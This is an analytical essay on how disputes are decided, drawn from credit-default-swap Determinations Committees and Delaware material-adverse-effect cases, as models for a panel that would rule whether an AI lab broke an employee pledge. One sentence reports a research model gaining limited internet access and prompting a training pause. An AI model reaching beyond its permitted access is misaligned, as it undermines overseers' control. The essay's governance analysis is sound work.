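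| Had a restructuring occurred by this date? | DC vote, yes to no | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | At least 80% for "no" | No |
| 7 October | 4 to 7 | Yes, from the review panel |
| 27 October | 4 to 7 | Yes, from the review panel |
| 29 October | 5 to 6 | Yes, from the review panel |
| 5 November | 5 to 6 | Yes, from the review panel |
| 12 November | 11 to 0 | Yes, from the DC |

The committee had already sent the questions about 7 and 27 October to review once. It took them back, voted again and still fell short of nine votes. JPMorgan was the only member to vote differently for different October dates, possibly because Ardagh announced on 28 October that enough holders of the secured and unsecured notes had consented. The three members that were not dealers, Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO, voted "no" on all four disputed dates, and their votes were enough on their own to block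 a "yes".

Under the contract, a restructuring can occur when the borrower agrees certain changes with "a sufficient number of holders" to bind all of them. By October, Ardagh had agreed the changes with more than enough holders, but the deal was still subject to conditions. For example, certain lenders had to consent, and a waiting period under US competition law might have to expire. The dispute was over whether an agreement binds all holders while such conditions are outstanding.

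Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan's *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* argued that it does not. It said that until the conditions were met or waived, a conditional agreement could not bind the holders who had refused, and that those who said a restructuring had occurred had to prove it. Linklaters, author of the 2024 review, acted here for six of the seven "no" members. At the hearing, the barrister for the "no" side offered a softer version, in which conditions that were mere formalities could be ignored.

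The "yes" side argued that an agreement counts as soon as the holders who have signed it have the power to bind the rest, even if it does not bind them yet. Failing that, it argued that people who sign a contract are bound by it under English law even if some conditions for carrying it out remain unmet.

In its *Decision* of 15 December 2025, the External Review Panel of the ISDA Determinations Committee (DC), made up of three senior English barristers, rejected the bolder argument and accepted the fallback. Every holder had bought notes whose terms could be changed by a large enough majority, so once that majority had committed itself, the holders who refused were as bound by the outcome as those who agreed. The panel saw no workable line between serious conditions and formalities. The barrister for "no" had put the test in several ways, and the DC itself had not known which conditions were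 still outstanding.

They acknowledged that their reading has an awkward result, because swaps could pay out on a restructuring that later collapses. They thought the drafters had intended this, and compared it to the bankruptcy definition, under which a petition to wind up a company can count if no court dismisses it within 30 days, even if one does later.

All three reviewers answered "yes" for 7 October, and therefore for the later dates. They placed the event on 29 September because Ardagh was by then committed to changing the secured and unsecured notes, even if the PIK notes had to follow another route. Seven of the 11 committee members (64%) had voted the other way, so even the pre-2020 rule would have let the reviewers overturn the vote, but only because they were unanimous.

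The panel had to choose the "better answer" of two, so it could choose "yes" without being certain that "yes" was right. It is hard to see how a burden of proof could affect the result under this rule, since reviewers who think the arguments are evenly balanced must still choose, and the panel did not address the "no" side's point about the burden. A pledge panel under the same rule could not answer "not proven". That is reasonable for the sake of finality when the dispute is about wording, but when it is about a fact, such as whether an engineer switched off a filter on a particular day, the rule could lead two hundred people to stop work on evenly balanced evidence.

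The reviewers also refused to rely on earlier DC decisions because the published information about each was "necessarily skeletal", so after 16 years of rulings the market had little usable case law on the point. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determination Committee Rules* (2026) would have DCs publish the main factors behind each decision. DCs would leave out dissenting views unless their members unanimously agreed to include them, although external reviewers must already publish their dissents. A pledge panel should publish dissents from the start, because it may rule only once every few years and later panels will need the losing arguments as well as the winning ones.

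Greece raised the same question of timing in 2012, but the answer was easier. On 1 March the DC unanimously found no credit event. Greece had already passed a law that would let a majority of bondholders impose losses on the rest, but the bondholders had not yet voted. By 9 March they had voted, Greece had used the law against those who refused, and the DC unanimously found a restructuring. At the end of December 2015, Portugal's central bank ordered five senior bonds of Novo Banco, a Portuguese lender, transferred back to the failed bank from which Novo Banco had been created. The date was clear, but in 2016 it was harder to decide whether changing a bond's debtor was one of the government interventions listed in the contract.

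People drafting a pledge can take two points from these cases. Each question should name a date, so that a "no" for 1 March does not prevent a "yes" for 20 March. The wording should also settle whether a decision counts before anyone carries it out. The example pledge says "starts using" a model, so a manager's approval would not be enough. If it said "decides to use", a panel would soon have to rule on an approval that was subject to a final security check, the same problem as in the Ardagh case.

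### What an 80% threshold does to the odds

Suppose each member of a DC has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, and the members make their mistakes independently. The probability that exactly *k* of 11 members are right is

C(11, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from 11. This gives 0.295 for nine members, 0.236 for ten and 0.086 for all 11. The right answer therefore gets the nine votes it needs with a probability of about 0.62. The same sum for a full committee gives about 0.65.

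| | 15 members, 12 votes needed | 11 members, 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer reaches 80% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answer reaches 80% | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Neither does | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Members needed to block | 4 | 3 |

On these assumptions a supermajority is almost never wrong, but more than a third of questions go to review. If the reviewers are no more accurate than the members, the procedure is less accurate than a simple majority vote. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time, so the whole procedure reaches the right answer about 96% of the time. A simple majority of the 11 members would be right nearly 99% of the time, with no delay for review.

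The threshold makes more sense if some questions are harder than others. When a question is so hard that members might as well guess, neither answer will reach nine votes about 93% of the time, so the question will go to people who can hear full argument. Ardagh was probably one of these hard questions. If the panel was right, seven of the 11 members were wrong about 7 October. If members voted independently and were each right 80% of the time, seven or more would be wrong only about once in 500 votes.

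Real members don't decide independently either. If 15 people each decided independently and were right 80% of the time, they would all be right on only 3.5% of questions. By 2012, the DCs had agreed unanimously on 96% of questions. To match that, independent members would each have to be right about 99.7% of the time. Much of the agreement is explained by how easy the questions were, but the members also read the same documents and hear one another's arguments before they vote.

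Shared information is dangerous because it hides mistakes. Suppose that half the time all 11 members follow a single legal memo, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each member is still right 80% of the time. The right answer now gets the nine votes it needs more often, 71% of the time, but the wrong answer gets nine votes one time in ten instead of one in 50,000. None of those mistakes would go to review, because the members would all agree. A pledge panel whose members had all seen the same leaked screenshot would run the same risk of a unanimous mistake.

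Shared interests mostly cause deadlock. Suppose a credit event has occurred, but two of the 11 members will vote "no" whatever the evidence. A correct supermajority then requires all nine other members to vote "yes", and its probability falls from 0.62 to 0.13, or to zero if there are three such members.

In the CDS market, a deadlock delays the decision by a few weeks. In a pledge that copied the 80% vote without the external review, a deadlock would mean that nobody stopped work, and three reluctant members out of 11 could cause one every time. Even a panel of honest and independent people would miss about 38% of real triggers under this rule. A pledge that cannot find and pay outside reviewers would do better with a simple majority of a small panel, and should choose members who would not lose pay if the panel decided that the trigger had occurred.

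### How long a determination takes

Over the five years before the 2024 review, the DCs dealt with 142 questions. They answered about 20% within seven days and about 57% within 30 days. The rest took longer, sometimes several months. Disputed credit events are among the slower questions. Ardagh took about ten weeks from the position on 7 October to the panel's decision on 15 December, although the review stage took less than four weeks. The CEMEX auction came 129 days after the 2009 question, compared with a typical 23 days for the region.

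The DC can decide obvious defaults very quickly. ISDA's 2012 note covered the ten most recent credit events in each of the two largest regions and found that the DC took an average of one day to announce a credit event in the Americas and three days in Europe.

AI companies work to shorter timescales. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended the pause on 1 October. If a panel had received a question on the first day of that pause and worked as quickly as the DCs have, it would have had about a one-in-five chance of answering within a week. The company would probably have resumed training before the panel ruled.

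The ruling would still be useful, because the example pledge concerns something the lab has already done and the three months could begin whenever the answer came. But a pledge meant to stop a particular training run would need an answer in days, and a panel could rule that quickly only if the facts were about as clear as a bankruptcy filing. Appointing the panel and engaging its lawyers and technical advisers before any question arises would save time. The CDS reviewers are drawn from an existing pool, without which the 12-business-day timetable would be unworkable.

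### What lab staff would have to supply

The DCs depend on standard wording. A swap on Ardagh and a swap on an airline use the same definition of restructuring, so what a DC learns from one case helps with the next. Lab staff could all sign the same text, with the same definitions of "starts using", "internally" and "in place". But the safeguard itself comes from each lab's own framework, so a ruling about a safeguard at Anthropic might help little with one at Google DeepMind.

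By May 2012, three years after they began, the Determinations Committees had considered 83 possible credit events and found that 63 had occurred, so traders could judge the committees by their record. Employee pledges have no such supply of repeated cases. A pledge panel might wait years for its first question, which would probably be difficult, urgent and bitterly contested. The panel could publish a practice ruling on a past episode, and OpenAI's July security breach would be a good one to use. Signatories would then see how the panel reasons before their jobs depend on it.

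Prior consent is the easiest of the three to arrange, because it takes only one more sentence in the pledge: "I accept the panel's determination as final." The swap market's experience with voluntary auctions suggests adding a second sentence, which would let signatories leave at any time except while a question is pending. The May 2026 LessWrong proposal rightly allows for people who revoke their pledge, since nobody should be bound by a promise like this forever. But if signatories could revoke it after someone had submitted a question, they could see which way the answer was going before deciding whether it applied to them, as traders could before 2009.

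## Decision-makers with a stake in the outcome

The firms that vote on a DC are among the largest traders of the swaps they rule on. Suppose a bank with one of the 11 votes has sold $200 million more protection on a company than it has bought, and the company's bonds have fallen to 40 cents on the dollar. If the DC finds a credit event, the bank owes $120 million. If it doesn't, the bank owes nothing for now and keeps collecting its fees.

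### The charge that members "vote their book"

Awrey (2015), in *Limits of Private Ordering*, called this an "obvious and potentially fatal structural flaw". A dealer has no reason to care how a vote goes if it buys as much protection as it sells and earns only a fee, as it does in theory. In practice, dealers can end up buying more than they sell, or the reverse, and a member in that position might vote for whichever answer made its own trades pay. Members could also support a colleague now in return for help later.

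At that time the DC rules did not require firms to separate the employees who voted from those who traded, although they did let an external reviewer with a conflict of interest step down. Awrey doubted that ISDA would police the dealers, since it depends on them for money and standing. Bad publicity also seemed unlikely to restrain the dealers, because outsiders can't tell from a bank's accounts whether it would gain or lose if a particular borrower defaulted.

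Awrey did not identify any vote a member had cast for profit, and conceded that the data needed to test the charge were probably not public. Awrey relied instead on the example of Libor, an interest rate calculated each day from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The same banks held contracts whose payments depended on Libor. American and British authorities found that Barclays had tried to manipulate the rate hundreds of times between 2005 and 2009.

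The comparison raises doubts about the DCs because Libor had similar protections. Each bank's estimate was public, and the calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters, so one bank could not move the rate far by itself. But a Libor estimate was hard to disprove, since it described a loan the bank might never have taken out. DC members base their votes on documents that anybody can read, and a bank that denied an obvious bankruptcy would look absurd. The danger of self-interested voting is greatest in close cases, where either vote would look reasonable.

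ISDA has replied that it publishes every member's vote and that no single firm can deliver a supermajority on its own. But the published votes don't show each firm's trading position, and a few firms can still block an answer. Most votes are unanimous, but that doesn't rule out self-interested influence, because a member can steer the discussion before anyone votes.

A better reply is that firms return to the committee with opposite positions. A bank that reads "restructuring" narrowly to save money this year may need a broad reading next year. This gives members a reason to interpret the contract consistently, though $120 million now may outweigh a hypothetical loss later. The incentive is much weaker in disputes about facts, because a bank's vote that a company did not miss a payment on 3 June is unlikely to hurt it in another case.

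No published study appears to compare members' votes with their CDS positions. Regulators could do one, since ISDA points out that they can see both for the firms they supervise, but they would have few split votes to study. If the DCs were unanimous on 96% of their first 900 or so questions, they split on only about 36. A firm whose votes were unrelated to its position would still vote in line with it on 24 or more of those 36 about 3% of the time, so only a strong bias would stand out. Even a strong match wouldn't prove bias, since a fund that honestly reads the contract broadly might both buy protection and vote "yes" for that reason.

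The remaining evidence is opinion. Linklaters' 2024 review for ISDA found a broad consensus that the DCs generally reach the right result, but nine of the organisations interviewed were DC members. Another person told the reviewers that suspicion of the votes was "relatively widely held", including among people who used to trade distressed debt at the banks. That person thought the suspicion was probably wrong but that it kept some investors out of the market.

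### The 2016 rules and what they leave open

In January 2016 ISDA announced new conflict rules. Carrier Management (2016) reported that members would need written policies on who made their decisions, how they managed conflicts and what records they kept. Under the rules, people who price, trade or market credit derivatives generally can't decide how their firm votes. A firm can make an exception for someone it considers "sufficiently independent" of the trading business. A policy that gives the decision to the legal or compliance department automatically satisfies the conflict requirement.

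These rules make a lawyer the decision-maker, but Linklaters found that the lawyer may know exactly how much the firm stands to win or lose, and that a trader may lobby the lawyer about the vote. Some members told the reviewers that they hid the firm's net position from its voters. Other traders can't check this, and any firm could drop the practice at any time.

Once the DC calls a binding vote, every voting member must take part, even if it has a conflict of interest, unless the borrower in question is that member or its affiliate. The DC secretary collects each firm's promise to follow the rules but does not check whether the firm keeps it. One regulator pointed out to the reviewers that the banks in the Libor scandal also had conflict policies.

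Linklaters wanted to bar voters from knowing their firm's net position and from discussing the merits with its traders. It also wanted to let them recuse themselves (step aside from a case) and thought independent audits highly desirable. According to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*, market participants did not approve the audit proposal in a 2024 consultation. Recusal would help if one or two members had unusually large positions. If three of 11 stood aside, the other eight could still decide by seven votes to one. But since the DCs recruit the biggest traders, a strict recusal rule might leave almost nobody to vote.

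Stricter rules could also drive away members that the DCs already struggle to keep. Besides the workload and the fear of lawsuits, conflict procedures make membership harder, especially for investment funds with small legal departments. If a fund's only lawyer sits beside its traders, the fund can't easily hide its position from that lawyer. Losing funds would not necessarily make the DCs more biased towards dealers' interests, though, because funds are more likely than dealers to have bet in one direction and so are not a natural counterweight.

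Money is a smaller deterrent, although it is odd that the dealers on the DCs pay the out-of-pocket costs of a service that the whole market uses. Linklaters suggested a levy on each trade, so that firms would pay in proportion to their use. One fund objected that dealers benefit most and should pay for everything. The levy proposal failed in the same consultation as the audit proposal.

### Bringing in people without positions

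If a firm can't reliably ignore its own position, the alternative is to find decision-makers who have none. Linklaters considered adding independent members to the DCs, letting the DCs send hard questions to an independent panel, and requiring them to send nearly all credit event questions to such a panel.

The independent members would be lawyers, such as retired judges, with no ties to any firm that holds swaps. They would vote alongside the banks and funds, and one of them would be the chair. A former judge would add skill in weighing evidence to the other members' knowledge of the market. Some of those consulted feared that the bankers would "bamboozle" the independent members, and others feared that the bankers would defer to them. Linklaters thought that a retired judge would be used to both problems.

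Linklaters recommended three such members because they could block a supermajority by voting together. Three are enough on a committee with 11 other voters, because a supermajority is 80% and 80% of 14 votes rounds up to 12. But most DCs in 2024 had 12 other voters, who would make up exactly 80% of the 15 votes and could overrule all three. Anyone who copies a blocking minority into a pledge should check how the threshold rounds for the number of voters.

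Under optional referral, a simple majority of the DC could send a question to the panel before voting. The panel would work from the DC's own documents and a published briefing, without the rival legal teams that make external review slow and expensive. One objection was that DCs would refer every difficult question. Linklaters saw no harm in that if the right answer arrived on time. A more serious weakness is that the members with positions would choose which questions to refer, so a majority that expected to win could decline to refer the question.

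Mandatory referral would remove that choice for all but routine questions. It would also eliminate the members' conflict of interest and much of their compliance work. The regulators Linklaters interviewed preferred it, and Simon Firth, a partner at the firm, later told an ISDA meeting that regulators were "very keen" on complete independence, according to IFR. Two market participants wanted a single law firm to make every decision. Linklaters opposed this because it would concentrate too much power in one body with no appeal. It preferred to start with optional referral and expand the panel's role if the results were good.

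That caution makes sense for a market that already has a working committee and dozens of questions a year. A pledge has neither, so its drafters would learn very little from a trial period and have no existing committee to placate. They could start with a fully independent panel.

### What has changed since 2024

In its 2024 consultation, ISDA found broad support for up to three independent members. The first reform to take effect, however, moved rule-making to the governance committee in July 2025. That committee can't take part in the DCs' decisions. A firm may belong to both, but O'Malia explained that its main DC representative can't also sit on the governance committee.

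The separation is limited, because ten of the 18 firms on the first governance committee were also voting members of the DCs announced in April 2026. One rule change that the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) sent for consultation that month would weaken it further by letting a DC adjust its procedures during a live case. Some flexibility is useful when a case raises an unforeseen problem, but this change would let firms with money at stake alter the procedure after they knew which alteration would help them. A pledge should forbid any change to its rules while a question is pending.

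Even so, these firms have moved towards giving up their votes. In October 2025 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee agreed to seek a new administrator on the premise that the process would evolve "to generally remove market participant decision making".

S&P Global Market Intelligence won the contract in June 2026. Its parent, S&P Global, had a seat on the governance committee that awarded the contract, but the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) had arranged for S&P Global and the other infrastructure firms to stay out of reviewing the bids. The administrator runs meetings and publishes results but does not vote on credit events. When ISDA announced the choice, it mentioned "agreed structural changes", including a move towards a decision-making body without market participants.

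A month later, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (DCs) were more careful, explaining in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026) that the appointment did not mean anyone had approved structural changes. Those would still need a public consultation and a supermajority of the governance committee. The DCs planned to hand over the administration in autumn 2026, but there is no public sign that the handover is complete.

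More than two years after Linklaters reported, independent members do not appear to have joined either. *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (DC Administration Services, 2026) lists only banks and investment firms as voting members, so firms with positions still cast every vote in the first stage. In February the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed allowing a DC to vote to send a matter straight to external review, perhaps with agreed facts, but left the idea for further work.

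### Who could judge an employee pledge

The people who signed a pledge are the obvious candidates to decide whether its trigger has occurred, because they understand the work and may be able to find out what happened. But a signatory who earns $100,000 every three months and has $400,000 of shares about to vest could lose half a million dollars by finding that it has. A signatory who strongly believes the lab is reckless might instead be too ready to find that the trigger has occurred.

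The conflict rules for banks would not help here. To the extent that they work, they do so by separating lawyers from traders in the same firm, but a signatory's financial interest is their own pay. Signatories also won't hold the opposite position next year, as a bank might, because a "yes" always costs them pay. Signatories whose own promise depends on the answer should therefore be able to submit evidence and argue, but not vote.

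Staff at rival labs would keep their salaries whatever the panel decided about another lab, and they know what "internal use" normally means in the industry. But they have a competitive reason to favour a "yes". If two hundred researchers at one lab stop work for three months, its rivals gain ground, and shares in those rivals may become more valuable. The same people may also have signed the pledge, in which case a broad reading of "starts using" could stop their own pay next time. Awrey's worry about exchanged favours would apply too, because staff at two labs could quietly agree to be lenient with each other.

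Letting a competitor's employees decide also raises practical problems. A lab will not show them its deployment logs, and rivals who meet to decide something that will slow one of them down need advice on competition law. The governance committee for the swap market opens its meetings with a reminder about that law. Rival staff would be more useful as witnesses on ordinary engineering practice, without a vote or access to the logs.

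Safety organisations have a stake that a list of shareholdings would not reveal. A group that has campaigned for years on the claim that labs ignore their own rules would find a "no" embarrassing and a "yes" good for fundraising. An evaluator that works inside a lab has the opposite incentive, because it needs the lab's continued cooperation. Some organisations may also depend on donors who own shares in a lab. The best protection is to limit evaluators to yes-or-no answers on the checklist and leave the decision to somebody else. Campaign groups can argue openly for a "yes".

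Retired judges have the least to gain or lose, provided they hold no shares directly in a lab. Most will know little about how labs use models internally, so they will need a technical adviser whose briefing both sides can see and correct. Their fees also make them dependent on whoever pays them. If a foundation that wants AI development to slow down pays them for each case, they will know which answer would please the foundation.

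Signatories could avoid this by paying into a fund when they sign. Three judges working 40 hours each at $800 an hour would cost $96,000, or $480 from each of 200 signatories. The judges would serve a fixed term and receive the same fee whatever they decided. The pledge could also borrow the three-year rule for external reviewers and exclude anyone who has recently worked for a lab. It should exclude former employees who still hold lab shares, however long ago they left.

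### Whether opposing interests cancel out

A panel can include people with a stake in the outcome if their biases balance. Suppose a panel of seven has two signatories who will always vote "no", two campaigners who will always vote "yes", and three neutral members who are each right 80% of the time, independently. If a simple majority decides, the four partisan votes cancel out, and the panel is right whenever at least two of the three neutral members are. That happens about 90% of the time, the same as if those three had sat alone.

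If the decision needs 80% of the votes, six of the seven panel members must agree. With two firm votes on each side, at most five can agree, so the panel can never reach a decision.

The balance is also fragile. If a third signatory who always votes "no" replaces one neutral member, a "yes" decision needs the votes of both remaining neutral members. Both vote "yes" for 64% of real triggers, so the panel misses the other 36%. When no trigger has occurred, the panel wrongly finds one only 4% of the time.

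| Panel of seven | Real triggers missed, simple majority | False triggers when none occurred, simple majority | No decision, 80% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven neutral | 3% | 3% | 42% |
| Two always "no", two always "yes", three neutral | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Three always "no", two always "yes", two neutral | 36% | 4% | 100% |

Real partisans are less rigid than this, and some would change their minds if the evidence were clear. But drafters can't know in advance how many will, or even which way each person leans. A signatory might be a worried campaigner or someone whose shares are about to vest. The swap market has the same difficulty. In the Ardagh vote, the investment firms joined the dealers who voted "no" instead of balancing them.

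Partisans find evidence and arguments that neutral people would miss, and external review lets them argue but not decide. A pledge panel could do the same, with three neutral members deciding by simple majority. Finding someone to argue "yes" should be easy, but the lab may refuse to take part, and signatories who hope for a "no" may not want colleagues to see them arguing against their own pledge. The fund should therefore also pay a lawyer to argue "no".

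## Decision by a court under material adverse effect clauses

A judge deciding a dispute over a material adverse effect (MAE) has no stake in either company, an independence that the swap market has struggled to find in its committee members. The judge hears lawyers for both companies and can order each to hand over its emails. But a trial is slow and expensive, and the wording the judge must apply is far vaguer than the definition of a missed payment.

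### The parts of an MAE clause

In April 2017 Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share, or about $4.3 billion. A year later Fresenius called off the purchase, and Akorn sued. None of the companies was from Delaware, but their contract chose Delaware's law and courts, so the case went to the state's Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, the judge, Laster (2018), explained how the parts of a typical material adverse effect (MAE) clause fit together.

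The clause begins with a general standard, under which Akorn would suffer an MAE if anything had "a material adverse effect" on the business, results or finances of the company as a whole. This circular definition is the usual one. Deal lawyers put little effort into defining how bad the harm must be and much more into deciding which causes count.

The Akorn contract also had carve-outs, which excluded harm from conditions affecting the whole industry or economy, war, pandemics, natural disasters, changes in the law, and the merger agreement itself. A fall in Akorn's share price, a credit downgrade or a missed forecast didn't count either, although its cause might.

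Finally, some carve-outs have an exception for causes that hurt the company disproportionately compared with the rest of its industry, which lets the buyer rely on the excess harm only. If a recession cuts earnings by 15% across an industry but by 60% at the company for sale, the buyer can rely on roughly 45 of those 60 points. In the Akorn contract, the exception covered industry conditions, the economy, war and disasters, but not changes in the law, so Fresenius would have had to accept the damage from a new law even if Akorn suffered far more than its competitors.

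The seller therefore bears the risks of its own business, and the buyer bears most of the risks that neither side controls. The usual defence of this split is that the seller can do more than the buyer to prevent a manufacturing defect and knows better how likely one is.

Fresenius wanted to be excused from its promise, so it had to prove an MAE by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its version was more likely true than not. Laster assumed that Fresenius also had to show that no carve-out applied, and found that it had done so. In a footnote, Laster preferred a division in which the burden of proof passes back and forth. Insurance disputes divide the burden similarly, with the customer proving the loss and the insurer proving that an exclusion covers it.

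| Part of the clause | Who bears the risk | Who would prove it under Laster's preferred division |
|---|---|---|
| General standard: serious harm to the company | Seller | Buyer |
| Carve-out: the harm came from a listed outside cause | Buyer | Seller |
| Exception: the company suffered disproportionately | Seller, for the excess | Buyer |

### Years rather than months

The word "material" got most of its present meaning from a dispute over the sale of IBP, a meatpacker. Tyson, a chicken producer, agreed to buy IBP but backed out in 2001 after IBP had a terrible winter. IBP's first-quarter operating earnings were 64% lower than a year before. At that rate, IBP would have earned about $200 million for the year, roughly half its five-year average. The clause had no carve-outs, and the judge, Leo Strine, refused to add one for swings in the cattle supply.

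Tyson still lost. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Strine reasoned that a speculator might care about one bad quarter, but a company buying another for the long term would care about the target's earning power over a period "measured in years rather than months". Merger contracts already deal with many specific risks, so Strine read the general clause as a backstop against unknown events that substantially threaten the target's earnings for a long time. IBP's business had always risen and fallen with the cattle cycle. Analysts expected its earnings per share to recover the following year, and even their lower forecasts were similar to its earnings in earlier troughs.

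The burden of proof probably decided the case. Strine was "confessedly torn" and said he reached his conclusion with less than ideal confidence. Tyson had offered no expert evidence of how much value IBP had lost, and had not mentioned an MAE when it publicly explained why it was ending the deal. A judge who is close to evenly divided has to rule against the side with the burden.

*Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008) made the test more systematic. Hexion wanted to get out of buying Huntsman, another chemical company. The court compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier to account for seasonal swings. Huntsman's 2007 earnings, before interest, tax and similar items, were only 3% below those of 2006. Its managers forecast a further fall of 7% for 2008, and Hexion's figures implied 11%. The court found that these declines fell well short of an MAE.

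According to the law firm Brownstein (2008), the court also established that a judge looks for an MAE first and considers the carve-outs only after finding one. Huntsman had done much worse than most of its competitors, which might have helped Hexion under the disproportionate-effect exception, but the court found no MAE and so did not consider it. Hexion had the burden of proof because it wanted to be excused and the contract did not say otherwise. According to Perkins Coie's *Hexion v. Huntsman*, the court advised parties in a footnote to assign the burden explicitly in their contracts, since it often decides the outcome.

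Judges have also used the IBP test outside mergers. Mondaq describes a dispute in which Interbake, a bakery company, tried to end a licence to sell Mrs. Fields cookies under a clause that didn't define "material adverse effect". The court applied the test's three parts (an unknown event, a substantial threat to earnings, and long duration), and Interbake failed all three. So if employees use the phrase in a pledge without defining it, a lawyer might well interpret it using a test about corporate earnings.

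### The collapse in Akorn's earnings

Before the Akorn case, no Delaware court had let a buyer out of a merger because of a material adverse effect. Akorn's results were much worse than IBP's or Huntsman's. Its revenue and profits had grown every year from 2012 to 2016, then fell almost as soon as the parties signed the merger agreement.

| Change from the same period a year earlier | Revenue | Operating income | Earnings per share |
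|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| July to September 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| October to December 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| Whole of 2017 | −25% | −105% | −113% |
| January to March 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

Akorn's profit had fallen by more than 100%, becoming a loss. The decline had already lasted a year, but Laster gave more weight to its causes. Akorn's three best-selling drugs faced new competitors, and the company had lost an important contract to sell another drug. There was no reason to think that the competitors would leave or that Akorn would regain the contract. By the time Fresenius terminated, analysts had cut their forecasts of Akorn's earnings for each year from 2018 to 2020 by more than 60%, compared with 11% to 15% for similar companies.

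Akorn blamed "industry headwinds", such as pressure on the prices of generic drugs, which would have brought the harm within a carve-out. Laster thought Akorn was merely describing its own troubles in more general terms. Even if the causes affected the whole industry, Akorn had suffered disproportionately. An expert for Fresenius compared Akorn with the companies its own bank had chosen as peers. With one or two minor exceptions, Akorn had done worse than all of them on every measure in every period.

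Akorn also argued that Fresenius could still profit from the deal and had known the risks when it signed. Laster rejected both arguments because the clause covered events after signing and their effect on Akorn, and did not mention the buyer's profit or knowledge.

This was the general MAE, and it allowed Fresenius to refuse to close but did not by itself allow it to terminate the contract immediately. For the right to terminate immediately, Fresenius relied partly on a second finding based on different evidence.

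### The whistleblower letters and the regulatory finding

In the contract, Akorn stated that it complied with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Fresenius could terminate the contract if the statement was untrue, Akorn could not fix the problem by the contract's deadline, and the inaccuracy "would reasonably be expected" to have a material adverse effect. The financial damage didn't need to have happened yet, but a risk of it was not enough.

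Fresenius received an anonymous letter on 5 October 2017 alleging that Akorn had broken regulatory requirements while developing drugs. A longer version followed on 2 November. Fresenius passed the letters to Akorn and used its contractual right to reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records. Fresenius hired lawyers who specialised in FDA rules and technical consultants who inspected four sites. Akorn left the matter to the lawyers handling the merger. Laster found that Akorn chose not to investigate because it did not want to find anything that might endanger the sale.

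The consultants found serious failures at every site they visited. At several sites staff could change or delete laboratory data, sometimes without a record of who had done it. Another consultant had warned Akorn about similar problems before the merger agreement, but by March 2018 one plant had completed only 32% of the required corrections and another had not begun. A senior quality officer had authorised a submission to the FDA that contained fabricated data. After the trial, Akorn had to tell the court that somebody had erased a database at one of its plants during a period of FDA inspections.

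The cost of fixing the failures was much harder to establish than the failures themselves. Akorn estimated $44 million, assuming a limited review would find nothing else wrong. Fresenius estimated $254 million in direct costs plus up to $1.9 billion in lost value, assuming Akorn would have to redevelop 24 leading products. Laster chose about $900 million, which is 21% of the $4.3 billion price. He described this as near the midpoint of the two estimates, although the exact midpoint of their totals is about $1.1 billion. An expert report gave some support to the $900 million figure by putting the cost of a two-year delay to Akorn's products at $808 million, before any spending on repairs.

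Laster then had to decide whether 21% was material, and the parties had offered little help. He relied mostly on his own "intuition and experience", which he checked against other signs of what investors treat as serious. For example, a bear market is commonly defined as a 20% fall in share prices, and buyers who claim an MAE over a company-specific problem then negotiate price cuts averaging 15%. Laster warned against treating the percentage as a fixed rule. The warning is fair, because another judge with the same evidence could have chosen $600 million, or 14%, and been less sure of the result.

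The regulatory finding is a closer model for the example pledge than the fall in earnings. A pledge about a lab's safety framework depends on whether the lab did what it said it would do. Akorn had made statements about its own compliance, an insider contradicted them, and the court had to decide whether there was a breach and how serious it was. The example pledge doesn't require a finding of seriousness, since any internal use without safeguard S triggers it.

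Anonymous evidence is better treated as a reason to investigate than ignored or believed outright. Laster said the letters gave Fresenius good cause to investigate before anyone knew whether they were true. Under the CDS rules, a single anonymous letter would not ordinarily be enough for a committee to start deliberating. A pledge panel could let such a letter start its enquiries but require stronger evidence before ruling.

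### What the decision took

The parties prepared for trial in 11 weeks, taking sworn testimony from 54 witnesses. At the five-day trial in July 2018, they introduced 1,892 exhibits and called 16 witnesses. Laster gave judgment in a 246-page opinion on 1 October, 162 days after Fresenius terminated the merger agreement.

Akorn appealed and lost on 7 December 2018, two days after the parties submitted the appeal. Delaware's highest court needed only three pages for its order in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*. The court upheld both MAE findings and did not rule on a third ground, that Akorn had failed to run its business in the ordinary way. In *Material Adverse Effect Clauses and the Delaware Supreme Court*, Slack and Glasser noted that the court described the record as "adequately" supporting the MAE findings, but wrote simply that it "supports" the findings about Fresenius's own conduct.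 They thought the court might have been reluctant to endorse all of Laster's reasoning. That may read too much into one adverb, but the order added no guidance on how to measure an MAE.

### How courts have applied the test since

Later buyers have found Akorn hard to repeat. In *AB Stable v. MAPS* (2020), the buyer of 15 luxury hotels argued that the coronavirus pandemic had caused an MAE. The contract carved out "natural disasters or calamities" without mentioning pandemics. Laster, who heard that case too, held that a pandemic was a calamity, so the buyer had to bear its effects. The buyer escaped anyway, because the seller had closed hotels and cut staff after promising to run the business as it had in the past. (In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE*, a 2021 case about a cake-decorating company, the buyer's own conduct became an issue.)

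In *Bardy v. Hill-Rom* (2021), Hill-Rom had agreed to buy Bardy, which made a wearable heart monitor. Shortly afterward, the rate that Medicare paid for the device fell by more than 80%. The court held that this was not a material adverse effect because Hill-Rom had not proved that the low rate would last for years. It also found that the cut fell within a carve-out for changes in healthcare law. Hill-Rom could not use the carve-out's exception for disproportionate effects because the only truly comparable company had suffered the same cut.

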